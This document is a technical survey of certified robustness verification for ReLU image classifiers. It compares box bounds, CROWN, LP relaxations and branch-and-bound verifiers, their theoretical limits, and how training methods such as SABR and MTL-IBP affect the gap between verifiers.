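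With the usual rule, the average lower bound on the margin was about −12 for CROWN-IBP and about −246,000 for LBP. CROWN-IBP uses its lines only in the final backward pass, while LBP also uses them to compute the hidden intervals. LBP's bound is probably much looser because its errors multiply from layer to layer.

Flat lines removed the failure but gained at most 0.12 points over box bounds. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to dead neurons, whose input stays negative over all the allowed changes and which box and linear bounds treat identically. Most neurons in the IBP-trained network were dead, whereas more than 95% of those in a normally trained network were unstable. To test the explanation, they replaced every ReLU in the trained network with a leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs, without changing the weights. The *Supplementary Materials for Towards Evaluating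 and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* show that the gap between the methods grew as that slope increased. At a slope of 0.01, LBP was already much tighter than box bounds.

Under the ordering theorem, CROWN-LBP should never give a worse verified error than box bounds when both verifiers get the same frozen network. The paper contains an apparent exception because it compares results from different networks. For IBP training on MNIST at ε = 0.4, it lists a verified error of 14.80% with box bounds and 16.13% with CROWN-LBP. Lyu and colleagues copied the box figure from earlier work and computed the CROWN-LBP figure on a network they had retrained.

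### The barrier for neurons relaxed one at a time

Better lines tighten the bounds only up to a limit. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, proved this for verifiers that replace each activation function with a convex region around its curve, including Fast-Lin, CROWN, DeepPoly and linear programming. The theorem assumes that the set of allowed inputs is convex and that each neuron's input affects only that neuron's output, as with ReLU. Under these assumptions, none of these verifiers can give tighter bounds than the LP with triangles, provided the LP is also used to compute the hidden intervals. α-CROWN can give tighter bounds than the LP only when the LP holds its hidden intervals fixed.

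For methods that work directly with the relaxed network, the reason is that no convex region around the ReLU curve is smaller than the triangle, as in the four-input example.

Other verifiers use a dual problem. They turn the network's equations into penalty terms and search for the penalty weights that give the highest bound. A dual can start from the exact ReLU curve, but it has the same limit as the triangle because the penalties are linear. A linear function has the same minimum over a curve as over the smallest convex region around it, which here is the triangle, so each neuron contributes the same amount either way.

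Salman and colleagues then computed this optimal LP for real networks, which took more than 22 CPU-years. The table shows certified accuracies, in percent, for three MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. I calculated them from the robust errors in the paper. The greedy method is a fast dual algorithm, and the mixed-integer solver ran for at most one hour per image.

| Training | ε | Greedy bounds | Optimal LP | Mixed-integer | Upper limit |
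|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.1 | 28.66 | 38.41 | 65.63 | 83.75 |
| Standard | 0.03 | 24.15 | 34.30 | 51.33 | 79.57 |
| Relaxed bound in the loss | 0.1 | 81.68 | 82.76 | 85.55 | 85.55 |

On the PGD-trained network, the best possible single-neuron relaxation, an LP, certified about 10 points more than the greedy method, and the mixed-integer solver added another 27. The barrier exists for all three networks, but it has little effect on the one trained with a relaxed bound in its loss, where the same LP came within 2.79 points of the true robust accuracy.

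The phrase "one neuron at a time" has a narrow meaning here. The barrier holds for relaxations that treat a neuron's input as a single number z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past it without relaxing neurons jointly, by using the separate inputs that add up to z. In the two-neuron network behind the four-input example, two inequalities of this kind are

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) \le 1 + x_2, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2) \le 1 - x_2 .$$

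Each inequality involves one neuron and holds for all x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1. Adding them shows that the sum of the two ReLU terms is at most 2, which is the exact maximum, whereas the triangle relaxation gave a bound of 3.

### What box bounds can never prove

Salman's barrier is about the loss in verifying a given network. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved that no choice of network completely avoids the loss from box bounds, even on a task with three data points.

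The inputs are single numbers. The points −2 and 2 belong to the negative class and 0 to the positive class, and the network classifies by the sign of its output. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier can be robust around each point at every radius below 1. A network with one hidden layer can achieve this by computing 1 − |x|. By the theorem, however, no feedforward ReLU network, of any size or shape, can be proved robust at every one of those radii using box bounds.

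A small family of networks shows how close one can get:

$$f_s(x) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(x-s) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x-s)}{1-s}, \qquad 0 \le s < 1 .$$

When s = 0, the output is 1 − |x|. For every s, the output is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside, so the network is robust around x = 0 at every radius below 1. For a radius r larger than s, each ReLU term can reach r − s, one at x = r and the other at x = −r. Box bounds treat both maxima as if they occurred at the same x, which gives a lower bound of 1 − 2(r − s)/(1 − s). This is positive only if r is below (1 + s)/2, which is less than 1 for every s. Box bounds therefore prove robustness only for radii below 0.5 when s = 0 and below 0.95 when s = 0.9.

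The general proof uses the continuity of the network's output. If a network is robust at all these radii, its output must cross zero exactly at −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network gives two inputs the same output, the box bounds of some interval strictly between them contain that output. They check this for each basic operation. For addition, if two pairs of numbers have the same sum, the point halfway between the pairs also has that sum and lies strictly inside the box around them. The box bounds of some interval strictly between −1 and 1 therefore contain 0, so they cannot certify robustness on that interval.

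Networks with one hidden layer face a stricter limit. Suppose points lie 2 apart on a line and their classes alternate. For any radius α up to 1, box bounds cannot prove a network with one hidden layer robust at α on 2/α + 5 or more points (with 2/α rounded up), however wide the layer is. Proof is therefore impossible for 9 or more points at α = 0.5, and for 25 or more at α = 0.1. The output must reverse direction each time the class changes, and the weights needed for these reversals accumulate towards the ends of the line. Positive and negative weights cancel in the true output, but box bounds add their absolute values, so at one of the end points the interval becomes too wide to exclude zero. Yet for such data there is always a network with one hidden layer that is robust.

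Mirman and colleagues present these theorems as an explanation for the low certified accuracies on CIFAR-10. I think the three-point theorem alone is too weak to explain them. It concerns networks that must be proved robust at every radius up to the midpoint between classes, whereas a benchmark fixes one ε. For any single radius below 1, the family above contains a network that box bounds prove robust.

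### The same function in different networks

A verifier computes bounds from a network's particular weights, and many different sets of weights can compute the same function. For example, ReLU(x) and ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) are equal for every x, but when x is between 0 and 1, box bounds give [0, 1] for ReLU(x) and [−1, 2] for ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x). Two networks can therefore give the same output on every image, and so have the same true robust accuracy, but have different certified accuracies under the same verifier.

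In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) asked which functions can be computed by at least one ReLU network that a given relaxation analyses precisely, meaning that the bounds equal the true minimum and maximum on every input box. They considered continuous piecewise linear functions because these are what ReLU networks compute. They found the following for functions of one input.

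| Relaxation | All monotone functions | All convex functions | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box bounds | yes | no | no |
| Linear bounds (lower slope always 0 or always 1) | yes | yes | open |
| Triangles | yes | yes | open |
| Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes |

Box bounds work for monotone functions because an increasing function is a sum of steps that each rise once. Every step is lowest at the left end of an interval and highest at the right end, so adding their intervals gives the exact range. The function |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is convex but not monotone, and its two terms peak at opposite ends. Box bounds add these peaks and so overestimate the maximum. With triangles, the two upper lines add up to the straight line between the ends of |x|, which has the correct maximum.

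With two or more inputs, the answer for triangles is negative even for functions that are both monotone and convex. One counterexample is the larger of two numbers, max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y). If x and y lie between 0 and 1, the maximum is 1. But x − y ranges from −1 to 1, and the triangle's upper line gives

$$y + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-y+1) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x+y+1),$$

which reaches 1.5. Baader, Müller and colleagues proved that no other finite ReLU network for this function makes the triangle analysis precise. This is surprising, as they point out, since bounding an increasing function on a box is trivial: its maximum is its value at the top corner.

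Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, extend the single-neuron barrier to multi-neuron relaxations and call the result a universal convex barrier. This is compatible with the last row of the table, because that result allows a suitable network to be chosen for each function of one input, while a complete verifier must handle any network. They restore completeness either by adding a polynomial number of specially designed ReLU neurons to the network or by dividing the input set into convex pieces. For single-neuron relaxations, adding neurons doesn't give completeness, and dividing the input set is less efficient.

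### Networks that box bounds analyse almost exactly

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proved a result that seems to favor cheap verifiers. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any tolerance δ above zero, there is a ReLU network whose box bounds are within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on every box in the region. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the theorem to a wider class of activation functions, called squashable functions.

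This is consistent with the impossibility theorems only because it allows a tolerance. In the three-point task, the smallest output over the interval from −r to r shrinks to zero as r approaches 1. An error of δ is harmless while that output is larger than δ, but for any fixed δ, the proof can fail when r is close enough to 1. In the example networks, a smaller error can also require a steeper slope. Their steepest slope is 1/(1 − s), which is 10 for s = 0.9 and grows without limit as s approaches 1.

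So box bounds don't, in principle, limit a task to low certified accuracy. If some ideal classifier has a margin above δ throughout the allowed set of every test image, a network exists that box bounds certify on the whole test set. The theorem doesn't establish whether training would find that network. It also doesn't help with a fixed network, because converting arbitrary networks into a form that box bounds can analyse is NP-hard, a result that Mirman and colleagues credit to earlier work.

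### Why exact verification is hard, and for which networks

Salman and colleagues credit Katz and colleagues and Weng and colleagues with proving that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A short construction shows why by encoding 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause requires at least one of three conditions, such as "v₁ is true" or "v₂ is false".

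Give the network one input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. This is a perturbation of radius 0.5 around an input whose values are all 0.5. Let the margin be

$$m(x) = \sum_i \big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i-1)\big] + \sum_{\text{clauses}} \mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b-c),$$

where a, b and c stand for the clause's three conditions: xᵢ if the variable should be true, 1 − xᵢ if it should be false. The square bracket equals the smaller of xᵢ and 1 − xᵢ, so it is zero only if xᵢ is exactly 0 or 1. At such values, a clause's term is zero only if at least one of its conditions holds. The margin is therefore never negative, and it reaches zero exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause. Deciding whether the input is robust solves the 3-SAT problem, even though the network has just one hidden layer.

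Unless P = NP, every sound verifier that runs in polynomial time fails to certify some robust input of some network. A better relaxation doesn't remove this limit. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* notes that computing the tightest relaxation of an entire network is no easier than the original verification problem.

But these are worst-case results, and a trained image classifier may not resemble an encoded logic problem. The theorems also don't predict how many percentage points a fast verifier will lose on a particular network. In Salman and colleagues' MNIST experiments at ε = 0.1, the mixed-integer solver settled every image within an hour for the network trained with a relaxed bound. For the PGD-trained network, with the same architecture and radius, it left about 18% of the images undecided.

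## Experiments that re-verify frozen networks

Only experiments can determine how many robust images a low-compute verifier will fail to certify on a particular network. The cleanest experiment is to run a second verifier on the same trained network, with its weights unchanged, using the same test images and the same ε. If certified accuracy changes, the cause must be the verifier, its time limit or the hardware.

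Only the images on which the two verifiers disagree affect the result. For a stronger verifier S and a weaker verifier W, the verifier gap is

$$\mathrm{Cert}_S(f) - \mathrm{Cert}_W(f) = \frac{\#\{\text{only } S \text{ proves}\} - \#\{\text{only } W \text{ proves}\}}{N}.$$

The second count can be above zero, but Mao et al. and De Palma et al. kept it at zero by running the faster verifiers first and passing on only the images that these failed to prove robust. Their figures for the strong verifier therefore include every image proved at any stage, so readers can't tell from them how many images the strong verifier would have proved alone.

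Freezing the weights matters because training is noisy. Mao and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds, and for IBP training on CIFAR-10 the certified accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.28 points at 8/255 and 0.68 points at 2/255. If the network were retrained for each verifier, a difference of a few tenths of a point between verifiers would be hard to distinguish from that noise.

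Clean accuracy offers a quick check on whether two results belong to the same network, because it doesn't depend on the verifier. For CROWN-IBP training at 8/255, Müller and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 33.38% in their main comparison and 33.18% after re-verification with the stronger MN-BaB. These results belong to two networks from different papers, with clean accuracies of 46.29% and 45.41%, so the drop doesn't show that MN-BaB certified fewer inputs on the same network. Two results for their own method, SABR, at 2/255 also belong to different networks, with certified accuracies of 62.84% and 62.57% and clean accuracies of 79.24% and 79.52%.

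Salman and colleagues in 2019 and Wang and colleagues in 2021 compared verifiers on small frozen networks. The table lists later comparisons, most of them on the larger CNN7. The rows from 2022 and 2023 are dated, since they describe the networks and verifiers of those years. Certified accuracies are in percent and gaps in percentage points. ImageNet64 is a version of the ImageNet photograph collection with 1,000 classes and images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

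| Study | Training | Data, ε | Images | Weaker verifier | Stronger verifier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, 2022 | IBP | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 10,000 | 34.97 (box) | 35.30 (MN-BaB) | 0.33 |
| | CROWN-IBP, weights uncertain | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10,000 | 53.97 (box) | 58.19 (MN-BaB) | 4.22 |
| | COLT | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10,000 | 60.5 (mixed-integer) | 61.02 (MN-BaB) | 0.5 |
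| | COLT | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 10,000 | 27.5 (mixed-integer) | 27.60 (MN-BaB) | 0.1 |
| De Palma and colleagues, 2023 | MTL-IBP | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10,000 | 51.35 (better of CROWN and box) | 63.24 (branch and bound) | 11.89 |
| | MTL-IBP | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 10,000 | 34.64 (better of CROWN and box) | 35.44 (branch and bound) | 0.80 |
| | MTL-IBP | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 10,000 | 23.65 (better of CROWN and box) | 26.09 (branch and bound) | 2.44 |
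| | MTL-IBP | ImageNet64, 1/255 | 50,000 | 10.87 (better of CROWN and box) | 12.13 (branch and bound) | 1.26 |
| Mao and colleagues, 2025 | IBP | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10,000 | 54.22 (box) | 55.99 (MN-BaB) | 1.77 |
| | CROWN-IBP | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10,000 | 49.92 (box) | 57.11 (MN-BaB) | 7.19 |
| | TAPS | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10,000 | 28.22 (box) | 61.27 (MN-BaB) | 33.05 |
| | SABR | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10,000 | 12.12 (box) | 63.61 (MN-BaB) | 51.49 |
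| | STAPS | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10,000 | 0.72 (box) | 64.21 (MN-BaB) | 63.49 |
| | MTL-IBP | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10,000 | 0.62 (box) | 64.41 (MN-BaB) | 63.79 |
| | PGD | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10 | not reported | 0 of 10 (MN-BaB) | unknown |

### Networks trained on box bounds

Müller and colleagues verified SABR networks with MN-BaB, whereas the published figures for IBP and CROWN-IBP came from box bounds. To make the comparison more even, they re-verified other groups' networks. They could test only networks that those groups had released, which excluded IBP networks trained at 2/255 and all IBP-R networks.

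For the IBP-trained network at 8/255, the published and re-measured clean accuracies are both 48.94%, so the weights are very probably the same. MN-BaB raised the network's certified accuracy by 0.33 points, or 33 images. The network classified only 35.43% of the images correctly under attack, so even a perfect verifier would have gained at most 0.46 points over box bounds.

De Palma and colleagues found much the same at 8/255 with MTL-IBP, whose loss at that radius weighted the attack and the box bounds equally. Box bounds alone gave a certified accuracy of 34.64%, and branch and bound added 0.80 points. Running CROWN as well as box bounds certified no additional images, either here or on their MNIST networks at ε = 0.3.

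In the 2025 results, stronger verifiers also added little to the certified accuracy of the IBP-trained network at 2/255. Box bounds certified 54.22%, CROWN-IBP bounds 54.57% and MN-BaB 55.99%, and attacks showed that no verifier could exceed 56.10%.

With the same architecture, test images and radius, box bounds and MN-BaB differ by 1.77 points on the IBP-trained network and by 63.79 points on the MTL-IBP one. A small gap therefore doesn't show that two verifiers are about equally strong, because the weaker one may already have proved nearly everything that could be proved.

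The CROWN-IBP result at 2/255 is the largest gain in Müller and colleagues' comparison and the least reliable. The CROWN-IBP paper reported 53.97% certified accuracy, and MN-BaB certified 58.19%. But Müller and colleagues tried both released checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), one labelled "best" and one from the end of training, and neither reproduced the published clean accuracy of 71.52%. They reported results for the better one, which reaches 71.27%. The 4.22-point increase therefore reflects both a different verifier and an unknown difference in weights.

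The verifier probably accounts for most of the 4.22-point difference. When Mao and colleagues trained CROWN-IBP networks from three seeds at this radius, certified accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.58 points. However, the mismatch in the released weights may have a cause other than the seed. The CROWN-IBP-trained network in their benchmark provides better evidence because all its results come from one set of weights. Box bounds certified 49.92% of the images, CROWN-IBP bounds 54.86% and MN-BaB 57.11%. MN-BaB's gain of 7.19 points over box bounds makes a gain of about four points on the older network believable.

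### Networks trained on attacks and bounds together

The gap is much larger when the training loss gives box bounds only a small weight. For De Palma and colleagues' MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the weights were 0.004 on the box loss and 0.996 on the adversarial loss. The network's clean accuracy is 80.11%. Branch and bound certified 63.24% of the 10,000 test images, and box bounds certified none.

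The figure between them, 51.35%, comes from verifying the same network with what De Palma and colleagues call "CROWN/IBP". For each image, this verifier takes the better of the box bound and the bound from full CROWN, which also uses backward substitution to compute the hidden neurons' intervals. Their branch-and-bound stage used β-CROWN to compute bounds and ran for up to 1,800 seconds per image. Except on MNIST, it could stop early on images that seemed likely to time out, so 63.24% may be slightly below what the full time would have produced.

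Networks trained with two other losses from the same paper gave similar results at this radius. CC-IBP averages the margins found by an attack with those from box bounds before computing the loss, and Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the two losses. Box bounds again certified no images, while branch and bound certified 63.78% for CC-IBP and 61.65% for Exp-IBP, 11.41 and 13.78 points more than the better of CROWN and box.

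On the larger datasets the gaps look small in percentage points, but the certified accuracies are also low. Without branch and bound, the MTL-IBP networks for TinyImageNet and ImageNet64 would each have lost about a tenth of their certified images. The ImageNet64 comparison is also selective, because De Palma and colleagues limited computation by attempting branch and bound only on networks with a box weight of at least 0.05. It therefore excludes networks with a smaller weight, for which bounds that take little computation would probably have done worse.

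Mao and colleagues' six networks let us examine the source of the gap more closely. Two of the training methods, TAPS and STAPS, are new here. TAPS propagates box bounds through the first part of the network and runs an attack in the rest, so the overestimate from one partly cancels the underestimate from the other. STAPS does the same but starts from SABR's small box instead of the full set of allowed changes.

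| Training | Undecided after box bounds | Undecided after MN-BaB | Share of these images that MN-BaB proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 1.88 | 0.11 | 94% |
| CROWN-IBP | 7.36 | 0.17 | 98% |
| TAPS | 34.40 | 1.35 | 96% |
| SABR | 53.44 | 1.95 | 96% |
| STAPS | 65.37 | 1.88 | 97% |
| MTL-IBP | 67.07 | 3.28 | 95% |

The first two columns of numbers are percentages of the whole test set. The last column is the share of images left undecided by box bounds that MN-BaB then proved robust. MN-BaB settled nearly all of these images on every network, so the size of the gap on these six networks depends almost entirely on how many images box bounds leave undecided.

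Counts of unstable neurons support the same conclusion. Mao and colleagues obtained a lower limit by feeding 50 randomly perturbed copies of each image through the network and counting the neurons that switched on or off between copies. Counting every neuron that box bounds cannot prove stable gives an upper limit. The two estimates are close for the IBP-trained network, at 0.97% and 1.26% of all neurons, but further apart for the MTL-IBP network, at 1.53% and 3.42%. Ranking the six networks by the difference between the estimates gives the same order as ranking them by the verifier gap, except that SABR and STAPS swap places. Some of the difference could come from the sampling, which can miss neurons that switch only at rare points.

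Fast verifiers can differ considerably from one another. CROWN-IBP bounds certified 23.31% for Mao and colleagues' MTL-IBP network. The better of full CROWN and box bounds certified 51.35% for De Palma and colleagues' network, which was trained with the same method for the same radius. Box bounds were useless on both networks, and branch and bound certified about 64% and 63% respectively. The 28-point difference between the fast verifiers' results probably comes from the hidden-layer intervals, which are wider in CROWN-IBP. De Palma and colleagues' network was trained with a lower weight on the box loss, which should if anything have made it harder to certify. Because the weights differ, the wider intervals are only a likely explanation, but running both fast verifiers on either network would settle the question.

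The largest gaps also depend on how researchers chose the networks. De Palma and colleagues tuned their training settings directly on the evaluation images, as is common in this field, using branch and bound as the verifier. Mao and colleagues also tuned theirs for certified accuracy. A researcher who had only box bounds would not have picked a network that box bounds cannot certify, but would have used something like IBP training, which reaches 54.22% under box bounds on the same benchmark. The 63.79-point gap is therefore the loss for one particular network when it is verified with box bounds instead of branch and bound. A researcher limited to box bounds from the start would lose closer to 10 points, the difference between 64.41% and 54.22%.

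The extra proofs took a lot of computing. Mao and colleagues needed between 1.3 and 3.5 days on a single graphics processor to certify each of the 2/255 networks.

### One strong verifier against another

COLT's published results came from mixed-integer programming, so MN-BaB replaced a verifier that was already precise. The clean accuracies agree to within rounding at 2/255 (78.4% and 78.42%) and 8/255 (51.7% and 51.69%), which suggests that the released networks are those in the COLT paper. Certified accuracy rose from 60.5% to 61.02% at 2/255 and from 27.5% to 27.60% at 8/255.

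Two strong verifiers can agree this closely and still both be well below the true robust accuracy, because they can fail on the same robust images. At 2/255, 66.17% of the test images withstood attack, including 5.15% of the test set that MN-BaB left undecided. At 8/255, the undecided share is 4.21%.

Mao and colleagues compared, image by image, the proofs found by MN-BaB and OVAL, the branch-and-bound software that De Palma and colleagues used. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, both verifiers proved 6,436 images robust, neither proved 3,549, and only one of the two proved the remaining 15. At 8/255, the verifiers differed on 9 images. Mao and colleagues don't name the networks, but among the certified CIFAR-10 networks in their paper, only the MTL-IBP ones have totals that fit these counts. If those are the networks they used, MN-BaB alone proved 5 images at 2/255 and OVAL alone proved 10.

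Pooling the two programs' proofs would give 64.51% instead of 64.41%. Mao and colleagues decided that this small gain was not worth the much longer computation and used MN-BaB alone for their main results. They also note that agreement is expected because the two programs rest on the same principles. A second failure on the same image therefore adds little evidence that the image is fragile. About 320 images in this test set withstood the attacks, but neither program proved them robust.

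Changing a single component of a strong verifier can matter even less. De Palma and colleagues compared their modified rule for choosing which neuron to split with the original rule, using their CC-IBP network for MNIST at ε = 0.1. The verifier certified 98.43% with either rule.

Differences of this size are hard to interpret, partly because published figures can vary without a reported change of verifier. For the CC-IBP network at ε = 0.3 on MNIST, De Palma and colleagues give a branch-and-bound result of 93.58% in one table and 93.46% in another, where they describe the network as the same one. The difference is 12 images, about as large as the gain from re-verifying COLT at 8/255.

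### Networks trained only on attacks

The extreme case is Mao and colleagues' PGD-trained CNN7 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. MN-BaB could not prove the network robust on any of the ten images tried. In the full test set, 72.41% of the images withstood AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. If the ten are typical, about seven of them withstood it too, and no verifier could have proved robustness on the other three because the attacks succeeded on them.

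The same thing happened in all five combinations of dataset and radius in the benchmark, both with PGD training and with EDAC, a refinement of it. In total, a hundred attempts on ten networks produced no proofs, though they covered only thirty different images because the same first ten images from each dataset were reused. The MNIST network for ε = 0.1 withstood attack on 98.97% of the test images, so very probably all or nearly all of its ten failed proofs were for images on which it withstood attack. With TAPS training, the same architecture reached a certified accuracy of 98.52% at that radius.

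Verifiers can certify many inputs for some networks trained on attacks. At ε = 0.1, a mixed-integer solver certified about two thirds of the test images for Salman and colleagues' PGD-trained MNIST network. But that network has only 200 hidden neurons, while CNN7 has about 230,000 ReLU units for a CIFAR-10 image, calculated from the layer sizes that Müller and colleagues give.

Müller and colleagues measured the share of these units that are unstable under box bounds at 2/255, averaged over layers and test images. It was 1.18% for an IBP-trained network, 3.67% for SABR and 65.5% for PGD training. If the averages held equally in every layer, this would mean roughly 2,700, 8,400 and 150,000 unstable neurons. Box bounds overestimate these numbers, probably most for the PGD-trained network, because nothing in its training kept it easy to bound. But branch and bound may have to split each neuron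 that really is unstable, and a thousand seconds is not long enough to explore many combinations of 150,000 neurons.

Re-verification reveals little about the PGD-trained network, because it detects a robust image that one verifier missed only when another verifier proves it robust. Mao and colleagues give no result for box bounds on this network, but box bounds would almost certainly certify next to nothing. If MN-BaB also certifies next to nothing, the gap between the verifiers is close to zero, as it is for the IBP-trained network. The two networks differ in their share of undecided images, which is 0.11% for the IBP-trained network and about 72% for the PGD-trained one.

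## Training sweeps that show when the gap opens

The frozen networks compared so far differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show which difference causes the verifier gap. In a training sweep, researchers train a series of networks that differ in a single setting and then run several verifiers on each. The most informative sweeps vary λ in SABR and α in MTL-IBP, which both control how strongly box bounds influence the training loss.

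### Shrinking the box in SABR

SABR propagates box bounds only for a small box, of radius λε, around a damaging image that PGD finds. If the box would stick out of the full set of allowed changes, SABR moves its centre to the nearest point x′ where it fits. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SABR}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{box}}\big(B_{\lambda\varepsilon}(x'),\, y\big),$$

where L_box(S, y) is the loss computed from the worst class scores that box bounds allow on the set S.

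With ε = 2/255 and λ = 0.1, the small box extends 0.2/255 in each direction. For a CIFAR-10 image, it fills about 10⁻³⁰⁷² of the full set, so a low loss in the box doesn't guarantee robustness in the rest of the set. SABR relies on the attack to place the box where the network is weakest. When Müller and colleagues centred the box on the original image, MN-BaB certified 27.4% of the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, compared with 61.0% for standard SABR. When they used a weaker, single-step attack to place the box, MN-BaB certified 58.2%.

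For the main sweep, Müller and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with λ from 0.0125 to 1 and ran box bounds, DeepPoly and MN-BaB on the first 1,000 test images. At λ = 1, which is ordinary IBP training, the three verifiers gave nearly the same certified accuracy. As λ fell, clean and adversarial accuracy rose, and the gaps between the verifiers' results widened. Certified accuracy dropped quickly with box bounds, even though the training loss still used them. With DeepPoly it declined more slowly but never rose. With MN-BaB it first rose, then fell once λ was too small to keep the networks verifiable.

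The pattern was the same at different perturbation radii, and stronger in a network with half as many filters. With 1,000 images, a certified accuracy near 60% has a sampling error of about ±3 percentage points, so the exact position of the MN-BaB peak is uncertain. The gap between the verifiers is more reliable because they all ran on the same networks and images.

In this sweep, shrinking the box lowers certified robustness when the networks are verified with box bounds, but raises it over part of the range when the same networks are verified with MN-BaB.

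The gap is widest at intermediate values of λ, where the network is still verifiable but only by a method more precise than box bounds. At λ = 1, MN-BaB certifies little more than box bounds do, and as λ approaches 0, it too becomes unable to prove robustness, as it was on the PGD-trained networks.

### Why box bounds fail first

For each wrong class, the box upper bound on its score minus the correct class's score is roughly d + r, where d is this difference at the centre of the box and r is the half-width of the interval around it. Training can lower d by classifying the centre more confidently, or lower r by making the network less responsive to its input. When the box covers the full perturbation set, r is large and dominates the loss, so training reduces r even when this lowers accuracy.

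Müller and colleagues measured this conflict by comparing the direction of the weight update from each robust loss with the direction of the update from the ordinary loss on clean images. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.56 for IBP and 0.81 for SABR with λ = 0.05.

A smaller box reduces r by more than the factor λ. Suppose the interval centres entering a ReLU layer lie between −1 and 1, with three quarters of them spread evenly below zero and one quarter spread evenly above. From the formula that Müller and colleagues derive for such cases, intervals of radius δ leave the layer with an average radius of

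$$\frac{\delta}{4} + \frac{\delta^2}{8}.$$

The output intervals have size 0.375 for δ = 1 and about 0.026 for δ = 0.1. Making the input intervals ten times narrower therefore makes the output intervals about fourteen times narrower, because narrow intervals rarely cross zero and switch on an inactive neuron. This effect can compound across CNN7's six ReLU layers. In trained IBP and SABR networks, the loss from box bounds grew roughly exponentially with the size of the box.

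Training on small boxes therefore does little to keep the box bounds on the full set tight. At 2/255, 26.2% of the neurons are active on unaltered images in the IBP-trained network, compared with 35.9% in the SABR-trained one and 36.5% in the PGD-trained one. SABR thus restores almost all of the activity that IBP training suppresses. Yet few of the SABR-trained network's neurons are unstable over the full set of allowed changes, unlike those of the PGD-trained network.

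This combination probably explains why box bounds fail well before linear bounds do. An inactive neuron outputs zero, so its interval has no width, while an always-active neuron passes its whole interval to the next linear layer, where box bounds lose precision. More active neurons therefore loosen box bounds even when nearly all of them are stable, but they don't loosen linear bounds. Branch and bound can handle a few per cent of unstable neurons on many images, but not the 65.5% that PGD training leaves.

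The weights alone are a poor guide to how well box bounds work on a network. Müller and colleagues list the average factor by which each of the seven linear and convolutional layers widens a box with equal sides. The product of these factors is about 350 million for the PGD-trained network, 19 million for the IBP-trained one and 170,000 for the SABR-trained one. Box bounds work best on the IBP network, even though the SABR network has the smallest product. The product leaves out the ReLU layers, where inactive neurons cut intervals to zero, and the size of the margin that the final interval has to stay within.

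### Reducing the weight on the box loss

MTL-IBP keeps the box at full size and varies α, the weight on the box loss, while the adversarial loss gets weight 1 − α. Training therefore ranges from adversarial training at α = 0 to IBP training at α = 1. SABR covers the same range with λ. De Palma and colleagues call such losses expressive because they rise continuously from the adversarial loss to the box loss as one parameter goes from 0 to 1.

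Very small values of α can matter because the box loss can be very large. If the adversarial loss is 1 and the box loss is 250, then both terms contribute about 1 when α = 0.004. However, values of α are not comparable between losses. In this example, Exp-IBP would give a total of only 1.02 because it averages the logarithms. De Palma and colleagues accordingly used α = 0.095 for Exp-IBP at 2/255 and α = 0.004 for MTL-IBP.

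"Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations" trained CIFAR-10 networks over a range of α with MTL-IBP, Exp-IBP and CC-IBP. It compared the accuracy certified on the first 1,000 test images by box bounds, by the better of CROWN and box bounds, and by branch and bound. As α increased, clean accuracy fell steadily. Box-certified accuracy generally rose, though not for MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP at 8/255. Branch-and-bound certified accuracy sometimes rose and then fell.

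At 2/255, the best combination of clean accuracy and branch-and-bound accuracy came with α between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP, around 0.01 for CC-IBP, and only in a narrow range around 0.1 for Exp-IBP. At 8/255, the best α was about 0.5 for all three. Müller and colleagues likewise settled on a larger λ for SABR at the larger radius, with 0.1 at 2/255 and 0.7 at 8/255.

This helps explain why published verifier gaps on CIFAR-10 are large at 2/255 and small at 8/255. Branch and bound is less effective on larger perturbations, so researchers who tune training for its result end up much closer to IBP at 8/255. Box bounds then certify most of what branch and bound can. The small gap at 8/255 comes partly from that tuning, and a network trained at 8/255 with a much smaller α could have a larger one.

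De Palma and colleagues claim that less precise verifiers need a larger α, on the general argument that the best α makes the network provable by the chosen verifier with the least loss of clean accuracy. They did not test this in a separate experiment, but their sweep at 2/255 fits it. Their MTL-IBP network with α = 0.004 was a good choice for branch and bound but useless for box bounds, which gave better results as α increased further. The SABR sweep supports the argument more directly, because the box result was already falling while the MN-BaB result was still rising.

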